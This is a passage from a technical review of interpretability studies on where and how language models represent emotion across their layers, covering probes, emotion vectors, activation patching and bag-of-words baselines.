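Maheswaran and Desarkar attribute the conflict with Tak and colleagues' findings to differences in prompts and datasets, and their results support this. They ran a last-token probe on tweets from the same collection in the same 8B model. Without an instruction, accuracy reached 0.57 at layer 3 and never rose above that. With an instruction to identify the emotion, it climbed to 0.81 at layer 25. Some of the late rise in last-token probe accuracy therefore depends on a prompt that leads the model to move information about the emotion to the last token.

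### The same words in different situations

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) changed only one small part of a prompt to separate the situation from the vocabulary in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They studied Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 using the emotion vectors described earlier. At every layer and token, they measured how strongly the activation pointed along a vector such as "happy" or "terrified", then compared the two versions of the prompt.

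In one prompt, a user who has been married for ten years says things have been really "hard" or really "good" lately. Both versions continue with the same sentence about throwing a big anniversary party. At the word that differs, the early layers show the largest difference in the "happy" signal. Over the party sentence, the early layers show almost no difference, but the late layers still show one. This late-layer difference is largest at "throwing" and continues at a low level through the rest of the sentence. It is very pronounced at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply begins. So the late layers carry information about the state of the marriage into words that sound equally cheerful in both versions.

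The anniversary prompt still contains a word with an obvious tone. The Tylenol prompt is a better test because its two versions differ only in the dose. A user says they feel really great, have just taken either 1000 or 8000 mg of Tylenol, and have no pain left, then asks for help getting more. The larger dose is life-threatening, but the digit 8 is no more frightening than the digit 1, and the rest of the message is cheerful.

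At the digit, the early layers show no clear systematic difference between the two versions. In later layers the difference grows, with the "terrified" vector more active for the larger dose. The effect is strongest at the colon before the reply, but it is already present during the user's message. The user is delighted, so the vector can't be tracking the feeling the user expresses. Sofroniew and colleagues interpret it as the model's assessment of the situation. Adding up the tone of the words would give both versions the same score, so this case is strong evidence that the late signal reflects meaning.

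The Tylenol comparison is weaker evidence about what the early layers lack. At the digit, the model has not yet processed "mg of Tylenol", because attention can't look ahead. No method could recognize an overdose there, so the missing early difference at that token means little. It is more informative that the "terrified" signal is elevated specifically in late layers even at positions after the drug and the dose. The comparison also uses a single pair of prompts and tests only one emotion. Emotion vectors are poorly suited to studying detection, so the early layers could contain a general signal of something wrong that the "terrified" vector misses.

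Negation gives a more mixed result. The researchers compared users who say they are feeling an emotion with users who say they are not. At the emotion word, the early layers respond about equally to both, but by the late layers the signal for the negated version has dropped to nearly zero. This fits the idea that early layers respond to the word and later layers to the meaning. But at "now", the last word of the user's statement, the early layers already distinguish the two versions, so they must combine some words, at least in cases as simple as "not" with an emotion word. At the colon before the reply, the distinction again appears only in later layers.

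The last experiment uses 16 scenarios in which two people have different emotions and a further sentence refers back to both. At the emotion words, the matching vectors are active from the early layers onward. When a later "her" refers to a friend who is calm, the "calm" vector at that word is weak in early layers and rises in later ones, while the vector for the other person's emotion stays low. The word "her" has no emotional tone, so the model has to identify whom it refers to and retrieve that person's emotion.

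These cases support a gradual change across layers from representing the tone of the current word to representing the emotion of the situation. Sofroniew and colleagues report that the early-middle layers represent the emotion of the current phrase, and that later layers increasingly represent the emotion relevant to the words that come next. The arrangement of the emotion vectors relative to one another is fairly stable from the early-middle layers onward, and the main change with depth is in which vector a given passage activates.

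### Features that drive the answer

In *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?*, Shu, Singh and ElSherief (2026) looked for the parts of the activations that change the emotion a model names, because a model may not use what a probe can read. They used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a list of many thousands, so that each feature corresponds more closely to a single concept.

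Shu and colleagues studied seven Gemma and Llama models using 9,870 texts whose writers reported their own emotions. They prompted each model to complete a sentence about the emotion a text implies, choosing from six. They first selected features that were strongly active for an emotion at the last token. They then set each of these to zero, measured how much the score for that emotion changed, and kept the features whose effects were concentrated on particular emotions, about 250 per model on average.

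The selected features typically first appear partway through the network, where their effects are weak, and become more influential in later layers. In Gemma-2-9B, removing the earliest ones changes fewer than 20 percent of the model's correct answers, whereas removing those in the final layers can change around 80 percent. Copying features from a text with one emotion into a text with another also has a stronger effect in later layers.

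Some of this increase would occur for any kind of information, because fewer layers remain to compensate for a change nearer the output. Shu and colleagues provide better evidence for gradual assembly. They removed one group of features and then restored the next group downstream to its normal activity. This recovered 73 to 105 percent of the lost score for fear, depending on the model, and 51 to 75 percent for disgust. Later features therefore carry much of the effect of earlier ones, as they would if the model passed an emotion along from layer to layer.

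The features also seem to capture more than a few telltale words. In a separate experiment, the researchers learned how much to strengthen or weaken each feature so that the model would name emotions more accurately. They then removed every test text that contained words or word pairs strongly associated with a label, and balanced the classes. The adjusted models still outperformed the originals, averaging 0.65 against 0.54 on a measure that weights all six emotions equally.

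However, Shu and colleagues also found a group of features that affected all six emotions about equally, which they excluded because they wanted features specific to an emotion. A general signal of emotional significance might well behave like that group. Every prompt also asks which emotion a text implies, so the study has no neutral condition in which to look for such a signal. It therefore locates the features behind categorization but does not establish when detection happens.

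### Early accuracy that does not carry over

High accuracy in an early layer can also be misleading. Shou and Guan (2026), in *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models*, studied jealousy of someone who does better than oneself, using eight Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They also looked for two of jealousy's ingredients: how superior the other person is and how much the activity matters to the narrator. They used the day of the week as a placebo.

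The researchers used 200 pairs of closely matched short scenes for each of these. In one pair, the narrator sings off-key in a talent show, and the next performer either sounds like a professional or does badly too, forgetting the words. They averaged the difference in activations between the two versions to get a direction, then tested whether that direction correctly ranked the two scenes in unseen pairs.

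Probe accuracy fluctuates widely in early layers, rises in the middle layers, and stabilizes near 100 percent in the middle-to-late layers. For some of the factors, it also peaks in the very early layers, but probes trained there performed poorly when Shou and Guan applied them to later layers. They suggest that the early peaks may be artefacts of superficial properties such as sentence length. Steering supports this interpretation, since pushing activations along the two ingredients had erratic effects in early layers and worked best in middle-to-late layers, while the placebo had almost no effect. In Gemma-3-12B, steering along the two ingredients worked consistently from layer 23 onward.

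The cross-layer test can't prove that an early signal is superficial. A model might represent the same information along one direction in layer 3 and another in layer 25, so an early probe could fail in later layers even if it had detected something meaningful. Success across layers is good evidence of a stable representation, but failure could mean either that the early signal was superficial or that the direction changed. Testing the early probe at its own layer, on scenes with different wording and length, would separate these two explanations. The result is still a reason to be cautious about a high score in layer 4.

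### What early detection means for this view

Keeman's result on detection without keywords is the hardest for this view to explain. In the tuned Llama-3.2-1B, detection reaches its ceiling at layer 4, while the attention step that Tak and colleagues identified in the same model comes at layers 9 to 11. So attention brings some emotional information to the final colon well before that step.

One explanation for Keeman's result is that the vignettes still contain words with an emotional tone, like "urn" in the kitchen scene. The matched neutral texts limit this, but the two versions in a pair differ by more than a single digit. The early layers would then need only to register tone, and the result would be compatible with emotion taking shape in the middle layers.

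Another possibility is the single gradual process mentioned earlier, in which "emotional" becomes readable before "grief". This fits Zhang and Zhong's curves and the early effect of negation in Claude. This explanation drops the claim that early layers register only the tone of words. It keeps Keeman's order without requiring two separate mechanisms.

Keeman's probes show only what is readable in layer 4, whereas the interventions by Tak and colleagues and by Shu and colleagues show that the middle and late layers determine which emotion the model names. But like Keeman's knockouts, these interventions test only the model's choice of emotion name, so they would have missed an early signal that affects something else, such as how carefully the model words its reply.

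Prompts like the Tylenol one could be used to decide between these explanations. Researchers could train a detection probe on Keeman's vignettes at each layer and apply it to many pairs of texts that differ only in a number, such as a dose. If the probe separated the dangerous version from the safe one by layer 4, the tone of the words could not explain the result. If it separated them only from the middle layers onward, its early success on the vignettes would look much more like a response to vocabulary.

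## The case that the order depends on the model and the emotion

Keeman and Tak et al. each describe a single sequence and expect it to hold for language models in general. Several studies from 2026 suggest otherwise. Some found valence at very different depths in different models, and others found that good and bad news take effect at different depths within one model. None compared affect detection with emotion categorization, so they can't show directly that the order of the two ever reverses. They do show that a depth measured in one model, or for one kind of emotion, may not hold for others.

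### Early in Gemma, late in Apertus

Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, compared two instruction-tuned models, Google's Gemma-4-E4B (42 layers) and the fully open Apertus-8B (32 layers). They computed emotion vectors for the 171 emotions used by Sofroniew and colleagues. Each model wrote nine stories per emotion, and then both models read both sets.

At each layer, the researchers found the *first component*, the direction along which the 171 vectors differ most. They correlated each emotion's position along this direction with human ratings of its valence, or pleasantness. A high correlation means that pleasantness is the main difference among the vectors at that layer.

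| Layer | Gemma-4, Apertus's stories | Gemma-4, Gemma's stories | Apertus-8B, Apertus's stories | Apertus-8B, Gemma's stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| 12 | 0.06 | 0.77 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| 16 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 18 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| 23 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| 31 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.59 | 0.76 |

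On Gemma's stories, the correlation in Gemma-4 peaks at 0.83 in layer 16, at relative depth 0.38. It drops to 0.14 in the next layer and never again exceeds 0.21. The pattern in Apertus-8B is almost the reverse. The correlation stays at or below 0.10 from layer 2 to layer 16, which is halfway through the model, but is above 0.65 on both sets of stories by layer 22.

The layer at which valence becomes prominent also depends on the choice of stories, even within a single model. In Gemma-4, the correlation first passes 0.5 at layer 2, near the input, on Gemma's stories, but only at layer 13, about a third of the way through the model, on Apertus's.

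The correlation with arousal depends even more on which model wrote the stories. On stories written by Apertus, the second component's correlation with human arousal ratings stays at or below 0.21 in both models. On stories written by Gemma, it reaches 0.45 in Apertus-8B and 0.43 in Gemma-4. Since the correlation improves in both models, the improvement can't come from a model processing its own writing more easily. Van der Ben and colleagues suspect that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity, but they did not test this.

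### What a low correlation can hide

A layer can represent valence even when the correlation is low. The first component captures only the largest difference among the vectors, so if another difference grows larger, valence moves to a lower component, where a probe could still detect it.

This probably happened in Gemma-4. Van der Ben and colleagues also measured how similarly any two layers arrange the 171 emotions, on a scale where 1 means the arrangements are identical. In Gemma-4 the score never falls below 0.73, even between layers on either side of the sudden drop. They conclude that the model preserves the valence information.

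The early layers of Apertus-8B may obscure valence in the same way. On Gemma's stories, the correlation falls from 0.37 in layer 1 to 0.09 in layer 2 and then barely changes until layer 16. Layers only add to the residual stream, so layer 2 seems more likely to have added something large and unrelated to valence than to have erased the valence signal.

Hollowell found that the directions that dominate neutral dialogue masked valence in Gemma 2. In emotion vectors built from the embedding tables of the 2B and 9B models, the first component correlated with valence at only 0.03 to 0.07. After Hollowell removed the three dominant directions, the correlation rose to about 0.5. Van der Ben and colleagues also removed such directions, but they estimated them from 40 neutral stories, whereas Hollowell used 500 dialogues.

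An early peak isn't typical of Google's models either. In Gemma-4, the correlation is 0.10 or less at layer 28, two thirds of the way through the model, while Hollowell's six Gemma 2 models all score above 0.7 at that relative depth. The gap may come from the studies' methods as well as the models, since Hollowell averaged over 1,200 stories per emotion and the Gemma-4 study averaged over nine.

### Gemma 2 and Mistral

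*Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (Choi and Weber, 2026) makes a comparison that doesn't depend on the first component. Choi and Weber gave Reddit comments from GoEmotions to Gemma-2-9B and the 32-layer Mistral-7B, and asked each model to choose the emotion from a list. They kept the comments that the model classified correctly and averaged the activations over all tokens. They then trained a classifier for each pair of emotions to tell the two apart.

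Choi and Weber treated the classifiers' accuracy at separating two emotions as the distance between them. They used these distances to draw a two-dimensional map of the emotions at each layer, then compared it with a map of human valence and arousal ratings. To estimate how well the maps would match by chance, they repeated the comparison 2,000 times with shuffled emotion names.

The match was statistically significant in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers but in only 17 of Mistral's 32, including all of the last 14. The classifiers were also more accurate in Gemma, where they averaged above 0.9 at every layer. In Mistral, their average accuracy ranged from about 0.55, barely better than chance, to about 0.89, and was lowest in the early layers.

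This is better evidence of a difference between models, because a classifier can use any direction in the activations. However, the two models contributed different amounts of data. Gemma classified about 19 percent of the comments correctly and Mistral about 14 percent, which left 20 emotions for Gemma and 16 for Mistral. Less data could make Mistral's maps noisier, but it would do so at every depth, and Mistral's late layers match the human ratings well.

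Averaging over all tokens lets the classifier use the emotion words in GoEmotions comments from the first layer. Gemma's early success may therefore depend largely on vocabulary. Mistral's early failure is harder to explain, since its classifiers had access to the same kind of words. One possible cause is the classifiers' penalty on large weights, which hurts performance in layers with numerically small activations. But Choi and Weber report that their main findings also hold with cosine distance, which ignores the size of the activations.

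### Bad news early, good news late

Evidence that the order depends on the emotion comes mainly from *Negative Before Positive*, which Sohan Venkatesh released in May 2026. Venkatesh used activation patching on three small tuned models (Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B). The study used 100 pairs of sentences for good news and 100 for bad news, about academia, careers and personal life. In one example, the good news is an acceptance to a dream PhD program and the bad news is a rejection. Each is paired with the same neutral sentence, which mentions only an email about the program.

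Venkatesh copied activations from the model's run on the emotional sentence into its run on the neutral one. He measured the effect with a score that rises when the model favours next words such as "congratulations" and "happy" over words such as "okay" and "noted", and recorded the layer where copying had the greatest effect for each pair. On average, this layer was 14% to 27% of the way through the network for bad news and 53% to 66% for good news, depending on the model. The same pattern appeared in all three subject areas, though less clearly for careers.

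Venkatesh compares the result to negativity bias, the human tendency to process threats faster than rewards, but also gives a simpler explanation. Words such as "rejected", "failed" and "denied" may be more distinctive than words for good outcomes, so the model needs less context to recognize them. If so, the experiment found a difference in vocabulary rather than a difference between pleasant and unpleasant emotions.

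The way patching works makes the simpler explanation more plausible. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that copying activations from an emotional run into a neutral one tests which activations are sufficient to produce the emotional answer. If the answer requires two pieces of information, restoring only one has no effect. A warm reply might depend on both "accepted" and "dream", so patching a single position would have little effect before the layer where attention combines the two words there. "Rejected" might be sufficient by itself, so patching it could have its full effect in an early layer.

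A patch at a late layer also carries over what earlier layers computed, as Heimersheim and Nanda note, so a late peak for good news does not mean that the model starts processing good news late.

The example sentences raise further doubts. In the neutral sentence about a job, a contract renewal "came through", which is already good news. In an example for Llama, the good-news and neutral sentences are both about hiking trails, but the bad-news sentence is about regaining lost weight. The bad-news patch therefore changes the topic as well as the valence, and early layers could detect a change of topic from the words alone.

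Venkatesh also tested steering by adding the good-news direction at its best layer to 50 neutral prompts. This raised the score for every prompt in the two smaller models and for 92 percent of prompts in the largest. Subtracting the direction lowered the score for 70 to 84 percent of prompts. A single direction at that depth can therefore push the answer both ways, which fits one valence axis at least as well as two separate processes. The bad-news direction, taken from the early layers, had a strong effect in Llama but a weak, flat one in both Qwen models.

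### Which layer counts as the peak?

The result also depends on which token positions Venkatesh patched and whether the "maximum" effect is signed or absolute. The appendix heatmaps show the effects of patching one layer and one position at a time, on a colour scale from negative to positive. But Venkatesh doesn't specify, there or in an earlier blog post, *Do LLMs Actually Feel Happy For You?*, how to combine these values into one top layer or which kind of maximum to use.

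This matters because good and bad news move the score in opposite directions. The effect of a patch is

effect = score after patching − score on the neutral sentence.

Suppose the neutral sentence scores 0, the good news 3 and the bad news −3.

Venkatesh cannot have patched every position in a layer, because the reported effects peak at certain layers. Patching every position would give the later layers exactly what they receive in the emotional run, so the effect would be 3 for good news and −3 for bad news at every layer. It would also be impossible for many pairs, because their sentences differ in length. For example, the bad-news sentence about the contract has 12 words and its neutral partner has 7.

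Patching only the last position would give a different curve. As in Tak and colleagues' experiments, the patch would do almost nothing in early layers and restore the whole emotional answer in late ones, so the effect would go from 0 to 3 for good news and from 0 to −3 for bad news.

Good and bad news would both peak late if the peak were the largest absolute value. If it were the largest signed value, good news would still peak late, but bad news would peak early, because 0 is greater than −3. A model that processed both in the same way would then appear to process bad news first.

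Patching one position at a time, as in the heatmaps, leaves a similar problem. The acceptance, the rejection and the neutral email sentence all begin with "I just". Since attention covers only the current and earlier tokens, the activations at those two words are identical in all three runs, and patching them has an effect of exactly 0. A signed maximum for bad news could therefore never be negative, and the "top" layer would be one where copying the bad news did nothing or made the answer warmer. With an absolute maximum, an early peak would be evidence that the bad news takes effect at that layer.

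Negative effects are a normal outcome of patching. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends measuring differences between output scores partly because this reveals components that work against the expected answer.

In the blog post, which covers 50 pairs per condition and two of the models, larger maximum effects go with more negative scores for bad news. The correlation is −0.64 in Llama and −0.80 in the larger Qwen model. An absolute maximum would naturally produce this pattern, but a signed maximum would do so only if the effects of patches in the wrong direction also grew with the strength of the model's reaction. The absolute reading is therefore more likely, and a plot of the signed effect at every layer and position would settle the question.

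### Pleasant words become readable first

Hollowell studied the same question in Gemma 2 by measuring how high each emotion's own word ranked in the output vocabulary, and found no early advantage for negative emotions. Based on human ratings, 50 of the words were positive and 87 were negative.

After the first layer of the 2B and 9B models, the median positive word ranks between about 1,000 and 1,900, while the median negative word ranks between about 6,700 and 11,300. In the two 27B models, emotion words become readable only about halfway through the layers, and the positive words enter the top 10,000 one or two layers before the negative ones. By the final layer, the negative words rank higher in all six models.

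Common words might rank higher regardless of valence, so Hollowell controlled for word frequency. The early advantage of positive words remained in the four smaller models. Hollowell did not run this control at the point where the words become readable in the 27B models, so the lead of one or two layers there is less certain.

These findings don't contradict Venkatesh's, because an early bad-news signal could strongly affect the answer without being readable as a word such as "sad", and a vector can favour the word "happy" in the first layer without influencing what the model writes. Hollowell also used stories about particular emotions, while Venkatesh used single sentences of news and scored the tone of the reply. The two studies tested different models, so neither can confirm or refute the other's ordering.

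### Differences between models and differences between methods

Steering has produced another pattern. In *Emotion Geometry in LLMs*, Camporese added a valence direction at different layers of Qwen3-8B, which has 36. Pushing towards positive valence worked best at layers 12 to 16 and backfired in the late layers. Pushing towards negative valence worked from layer 8 through layer 20. The negative range starts earlier but also ends later, so this isn't the sequence Venkatesh reports. The test used only four prompts, and Camporese treats it as a pilot.

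Camporese's probes also distinguished high from low arousal before they distinguished positive from negative valence. Accuracy levelled off by layer 8 for arousal and around layer 12 for valence. In Hollowell's embedding tables, which come before the first layer, valence already correlates moderately with human ratings (about 0.5), while arousal correlates only weakly (0.13 to 0.18). The models differ here too, but so does nearly everything else about the two studies. Camporese trained probes to classify individual texts, while Hollowell compared the average positions of whole emotions with the human ratings.

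The evidence for a difference between models is strongest where researchers used the same procedure on both. Mistral-7B's early layers separate emotions much less well than Gemma-2-9B's. Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B also differ clearly in their later layers, whichever model wrote the stories, although the difference is in what dominates the emotion vectors, and the information they contain may not differ. Neither comparison establishes the cause, because the models differ in both architecture and training data.

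The depth at which valence appears in Gemma-4 depends heavily on the stories used, so researchers shouldn't treat it as a fixed property of the model. Studies disagree about whether positive or negative valence appears first, but each measured something different, so the disagreement can't yet be attributed to models or emotions. They also compared only pleasant with unpleasant emotions, which provides little evidence about whether, for example, grief and rage follow different sequences.

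The depth of emotion signals varies between models, but that doesn't mean the order does. In all six of Keeman's models, detection reached its ceiling before categorization peaked. To show that the order varies, researchers would need to find a model that distinguishes specific emotions before it distinguishes emotional text from neutral text, and none of these studies has looked for one.

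## Whether the early signal is more than vocabulary

The order that Keeman found is evidence about emotion only if the early probes detect emotional significance rather than words that are common in emotional scenes. Banning emotion words doesn't settle this, as the example of "urn" showed. "Died" and "withdrawal" name no emotion either, but language models learn embeddings from the contexts in which words appear, so the vectors for these words can reflect an association with distressing events before any layer has run. A probe that combines enough of these associations could separate emotional from neutral texts even if the activations held no information about who did what to whom.

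### The same college fund in different words

Keeman's AIPsy-Affect collection, released in April 2026, contains 192 emotional vignettes written without emotion keywords, spread evenly over six topics such as medical failure and inheritance. Each vignette has a neutral version that keeps the characters, objects, setting, approximate length and sentence structure, but replaces whatever makes the situation emotional with routine details.

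The example about the daughter's college fund shows how much this leaves open. The rage version has 82 words and the neutral version has 81. The table lists the words that occur in only one version, excluding small words such as "just" and "then".

| Part of the scene | Only in the rage version | Only in the neutral version |
|---|---|---|
| The papers | floor, thrown | sorted |
| The balance | zero | grown, four, percent, quarter |
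| The brother | signature, withdrawal, form, separate, transactions, reporting, threshold | co-signed, original, account, deposits, logged, automatic |
| The latest date | sat, told, should, put, more, money, girl's, future | met, dinner |
| The phone | down, again | check, online, portal, set, aside, added, figures, spreadsheet, updating |

Including small words, each version uses 64 different words, 28 of which do not appear in the other. The punctuation also differs, since the rage version has eight sentences and the neutral version has six. The rage version ends with three very short sentences about picking up the phone. Full stops are also tokens, and in Keeman's earlier study punctuation received much of the attention at the final colon.

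Keeman is right that, given the matching, a representation that separates the two versions can't be relying on emotion words. But it could still be relying on other differences in wording, such as "withdrawal" against "deposits", so the matching doesn't support Keeman's second conclusion, that the representation must in principle be tracking the emotion rather than the surface of the text.

A probe could recognise neutral texts by words that recur across them, though a word that occurs in only one text, such as "spreadsheet", can't help it with the others. Every neutral version replaces drama with routine, and words for checking, logging and updating fit routine scenes on almost any topic. Keeman describes the neutral texts of the March study as "comparatively flat, procedural descriptions", so such words may well be common in them.

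### What existing tools find in the texts

Keeman ran three existing tools over AIPsy-Affect, none of them trained on it. For comparison, Keeman ran them on 90 texts from crowd-enVENT, most of which are rich in emotion words.

VADER is a program that looks up each word's pleasantness in a dictionary and combines the values using a few rules. It scores the emotional vignettes as more negative than the neutral texts (p of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰). Keeman found no emotion names among the words that VADER rates as strongly pleasant or unpleasant. The most frequent were "hand" (40 times), "block" (23) and "clean" (16), while "death" and "died" appeared eight times each. So a dictionary can partly separate the two groups of texts using only words for things and events.

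Keeman replies that VADER's scores don't follow the intended emotions. The median score is slightly positive for rage, grief and loathing, and clearly negative for amazement (−0.45). This is a good argument that the vignettes contain no disguised emotion names. But it has little bearing on detection, because a detector needs only some difference between emotional and neutral texts, even if it gets the pleasantness wrong.

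The NRC lexicon links about 14,000 English words to eight emotions and to positive or negative tone. It barely separates the vignettes from the neutral texts. Emotion-linked words make up 6.0 percent of the vignettes and 7.1 percent of the neutral texts, and negative words make up 1.3 and 0.9 percent, respectively. The lexicon also does not separate the eight emotions from one another.

The third tool is a small transformer that other researchers trained to sort Reddit comments into seven classes. It gives the vignettes a mean probability of 0.44 of being emotional, compared with 0.24 for the neutral texts. It names the right emotion for only 5.2 percent of the vignettes, against 82.5 percent of the keyword-rich texts. Keeman sees the same pattern here as in the language models, where emotion is still detected but no longer categorized correctly.

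That 5.2 percent is lower than the 14.3 percent expected from guessing among seven classes, which suggests a systematic cause. Keeman finds that the classifier leans towards disgust for most of the emotions. It also scores the average vignette below 0.5 for being emotional at all, so it probably labels many vignettes neutral, which can't be the right emotion. Probes on the language models recover the emotion with an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.99, so the text contains the information needed to name it. The low figure therefore mostly reflects the classifier's training on comments full of emotion words.

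The contextual classifier separates the emotional texts from the neutral ones only slightly better than VADER, a dictionary that nobody adapted to these texts. The classifier's AUROC is 0.73. VADER's is 0.69, counting a more negative score as a sign of emotion, and the NRC lexicon's share of negative words gives 0.61. These figures come from Keeman's Mann–Whitney tests, which compare every emotional text with every neutral one, so dividing each test statistic by the number of pairs (192 × 192) gives an AUROC. Keeman, however, concludes that dictionaries can't recover the emotion in these texts and that a tool sensitive to context can.

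### What a good probe score leaves open

An AUROC of 0.69 is still far below the 1.000 of Keeman's probes. But the probes have an advantage over VADER because they learn from the vignettes which signals are useful.

Only scores on held-out texts count as evidence. Fitting the training texts means solving at most 192 equations in at least 2,048 unknowns, which is almost always possible whatever the labels.

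Even then, a probe might be learning the task from scratch rather than reading something the model already represents. Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to tell these apart, as *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (Khan, Bin Ather and colleagues, 2026) recounts. The researcher assigns each word a random class, so "table" might always belong to class 3, and trains the same kind of probe to predict these classes. If the probe does almost as well on this as on the real task, its accuracy on the real task is little evidence about what the model represents. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) adds another check by compressing the activations to a few dimensions before training the probe. The probe then has few weights and little room to learn the task by itself, so accuracy that holds up must come from the activations.

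The choice of probe matters for the same reason. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) points out that a sufficiently flexible probe can succeed through its own expressive power. Linear probes like Keeman's are among the least prone to this.

All these precautions test whether the activations contain the information, not what the information is. A probe that had learned to weigh the words "withdrawal" and "deposits" against each other would do well on held-out texts, do poorly on random labels and still work after compression.

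To rule that out, researchers need a second classifier that learns from the same texts and sees only the words. The usual choice is TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency. It replaces each text with a list of word weights,

weight of a word = (its count in the text) × log(number of texts ÷ number of texts containing it),

so that words found everywhere count for little. A linear classifier then learns from these lists, with the same division into training and test texts as the probe. Because word order plays no part, this is a "bag-of-words" baseline. Whatever the probe achieves beyond it must come from something other than word counts.

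Keeman reports no trained bag-of-words baseline. The March study instead counts matches against fixed lists of about 20 to 25 terms for each of six emotions, plus about 35 pleasant and 35 unpleasant words. Nearly all the vignettes contain no emotion term and at most one pleasant or unpleasant word. Keeman infers that the probes' success can't come from cues available to a bag-of-words classifier. But these lists of some 200 words would miss a word like "urn", which a trained classifier could learn to use as a cue.

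The split between training and test sets makes this concern more pressing. In the March set, each combination of emotion and topic has four vignettes. When one of the four bereavement scenes is in the test set, most of the other three are usually in the training set, along with any words they share. A stricter test would train the probe on some topics and test it on another. AIPsy-Affect suits this well because all eight emotions appear in each of its six topics. If a probe had learned to rely on the word "withdrawal" from stories about financial betrayal, that word would not help it classify stories set in a hospital.

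### The vivid texts

The control Keeman did run, on 24 vivid neutral texts, tests for vividness, not vocabulary. The texts describe subjects such as watchmaking, cave formations, a morning market and vineyard work. They match the emotional vignettes in sensory detail and average 105 words, against 116 for the vignettes. Keeman trained the detection probe on all 192 original texts, froze it, and applied it to the new ones. He ran this test on only one model, the tuned Llama-3.2-1B.

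At layer 10, the probe gave the vivid texts a mean probability of 0.04 for "emotional", compared with 0.999 for the emotional vignettes. Among the vivid texts, landscapes averaged 0.11 and routine processes 0.003, and the highest score was 0.34, for a description of a salt flat. Vividness therefore explains very little of the probe's output at that layer.

The probe's mean probability for the vivid texts is 0.32 at layer 0, where some of them score above 0.5. It falls below 0.17 by layer 7 and reaches 0.04 at layer 10. Keeman says the confusion clears up in the same layers where detection peaks, but in this model detection reaches its ceiling at layer 4 (relative depth 0.25), well before layer 10 (0.63). If the decline is steady, the mean for the vivid texts is still around 0.2 at layer 4, where the probe already scores perfectly on the matched texts. That perfect score is therefore compatible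 with a signal that partly reflects something other than emotion.

The control result also becomes clear at layers 9 to 11, the same layers where Tak and colleagues found that attention carries the emotion to the last token in this model. One reading is that the early probe responds to a rough mixture of tone, vividness and vocabulary, and that the later layers supply something closer to the meaning of the scene.

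The falling probabilities may exaggerate the change. A logistic probe gives more extreme probabilities when its training groups lie further apart, so the vivid texts' probabilities could fall towards 0 merely because later layers separate those two groups more widely. Computing the AUROC between the 96 emotional vignettes and the 24 vivid texts at every layer would avoid this distortion. An AUROC of 1 as early as layer 4 would remove the vividness problem.

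Low scores on vivid but emotionally neutral texts would rule out richness of description as an explanation for the signal, but not vocabulary. A text about a lathe or a tidal flat is unlikely to contain "died" or "withdrawal", so a probe that relied on such words would also give it a low score. These texts therefore can't show whether the probe responds to the meaning of an event or to the words that usually accompany it.

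### How layer 0 can carry a signal

The 0.32 is hard to reconcile with Keeman's description of layer 0 as the token embeddings, before any layer has run. Keeman says the probe there works like a bag-of-words classifier, but it reads only the final colon, whose embedding is the same in every prompt. The token's position doesn't change that embedding either, because Llama models add position later, inside attention. With equally many emotional and neutral training texts, the probe should therefore output 0.5 for every prompt. Zhang and Zhong's probes do score at chance at this point.

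A mean of 0.32, with some texts above 0.5, is impossible under that description. "Layer 0" in this analysis may be the output of the first layer, but elsewhere in the study Keeman lists a peak at layer 32 of a 32-layer model, which is possible only if layer 0 is the embeddings. Alternatively, Keeman may have used a different position in this analysis, or averaged over several, despite reporting that the position was the same. The extraction code, which Keeman lists as public, would show which explanation is right.

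If layer 0 is really the first layer's output, Keeman may already have the missing baseline. In the first layer, each attention head computes at the colon a sum of the form

a₁ V x₁ + a₂ V x₂ + … + aₙ V xₙ,

where x₁ to xₙ are the embeddings of the tokens in the prompt, V is a fixed matrix, and the weights a₁ to aₙ add up to 1. No token has yet exchanged information with any other, so apart from some influence of position on the weights, this is a weighted bag of words. A detection probe at that point would measure how far the model's own word vectors go before the model combines them into anything larger. Keeman gives the layer at which detection reaches its ceiling in each model but not the scores in the layers below it, and the score after the first layer is the one that matters most here.

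The same sum explains why detection may need a few layers to reach its ceiling even if it depends only on vocabulary. The representation at the colon starts with no information about the text, so attention first has to gather it from the words. We would therefore expect detection to rise over the first three to six layers whether it reflects a summary of the words or a grasp of the situation. Detection is also no worse in a model with one billion parameters than in one with nine billion, which fits a vocabulary account because both can easily summarize words.

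From the second layer on, the signal could reflect more than single words, because each token's vector can include information from earlier tokens. "Zero" can change the vector for "balance", and the colon's vector can then include the result. Claude's early response to negation suggests that four layers are enough for some of this. The architecture therefore allows the signal at layer 4 to come from either single words or their combined meaning.

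### How far words alone go

Other researchers have measured how well vocabulary predicts emotion labels, and the scores are high enough to matter. Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, studied the tuned Llama-3.2-3B with 4,000 short descriptions of situations, 400 for each of ten emotions. Some descriptions contain emotion words, but others don't, such as "Passing of my mother", labeled "devastated". The researchers averaged the activations over all the tokens in each text, trained a probe at each layer, and compared it with several baselines on the same held-out texts.

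| What the classifier learns from | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Activations with shuffled labels | 10.6% |
| TF-IDF word weights | 54.6% |
| Token embeddings, no layer run | 54.5% |
| Activations at layer 11 of 28 | 63.6% |

Guessing would give 10 percent accuracy. The shuffled labels are a control task, and the result shows that the probe's accuracy depends on a real relation between the representations and the labels. The two word-based baselines score almost the same, as expected, because an average of token embeddings is another form of bag of words. Words alone provide 83 percent of the best layer's gain over chance. The layers add only nine points, far less than the 63.6 percent score would suggest on its own.

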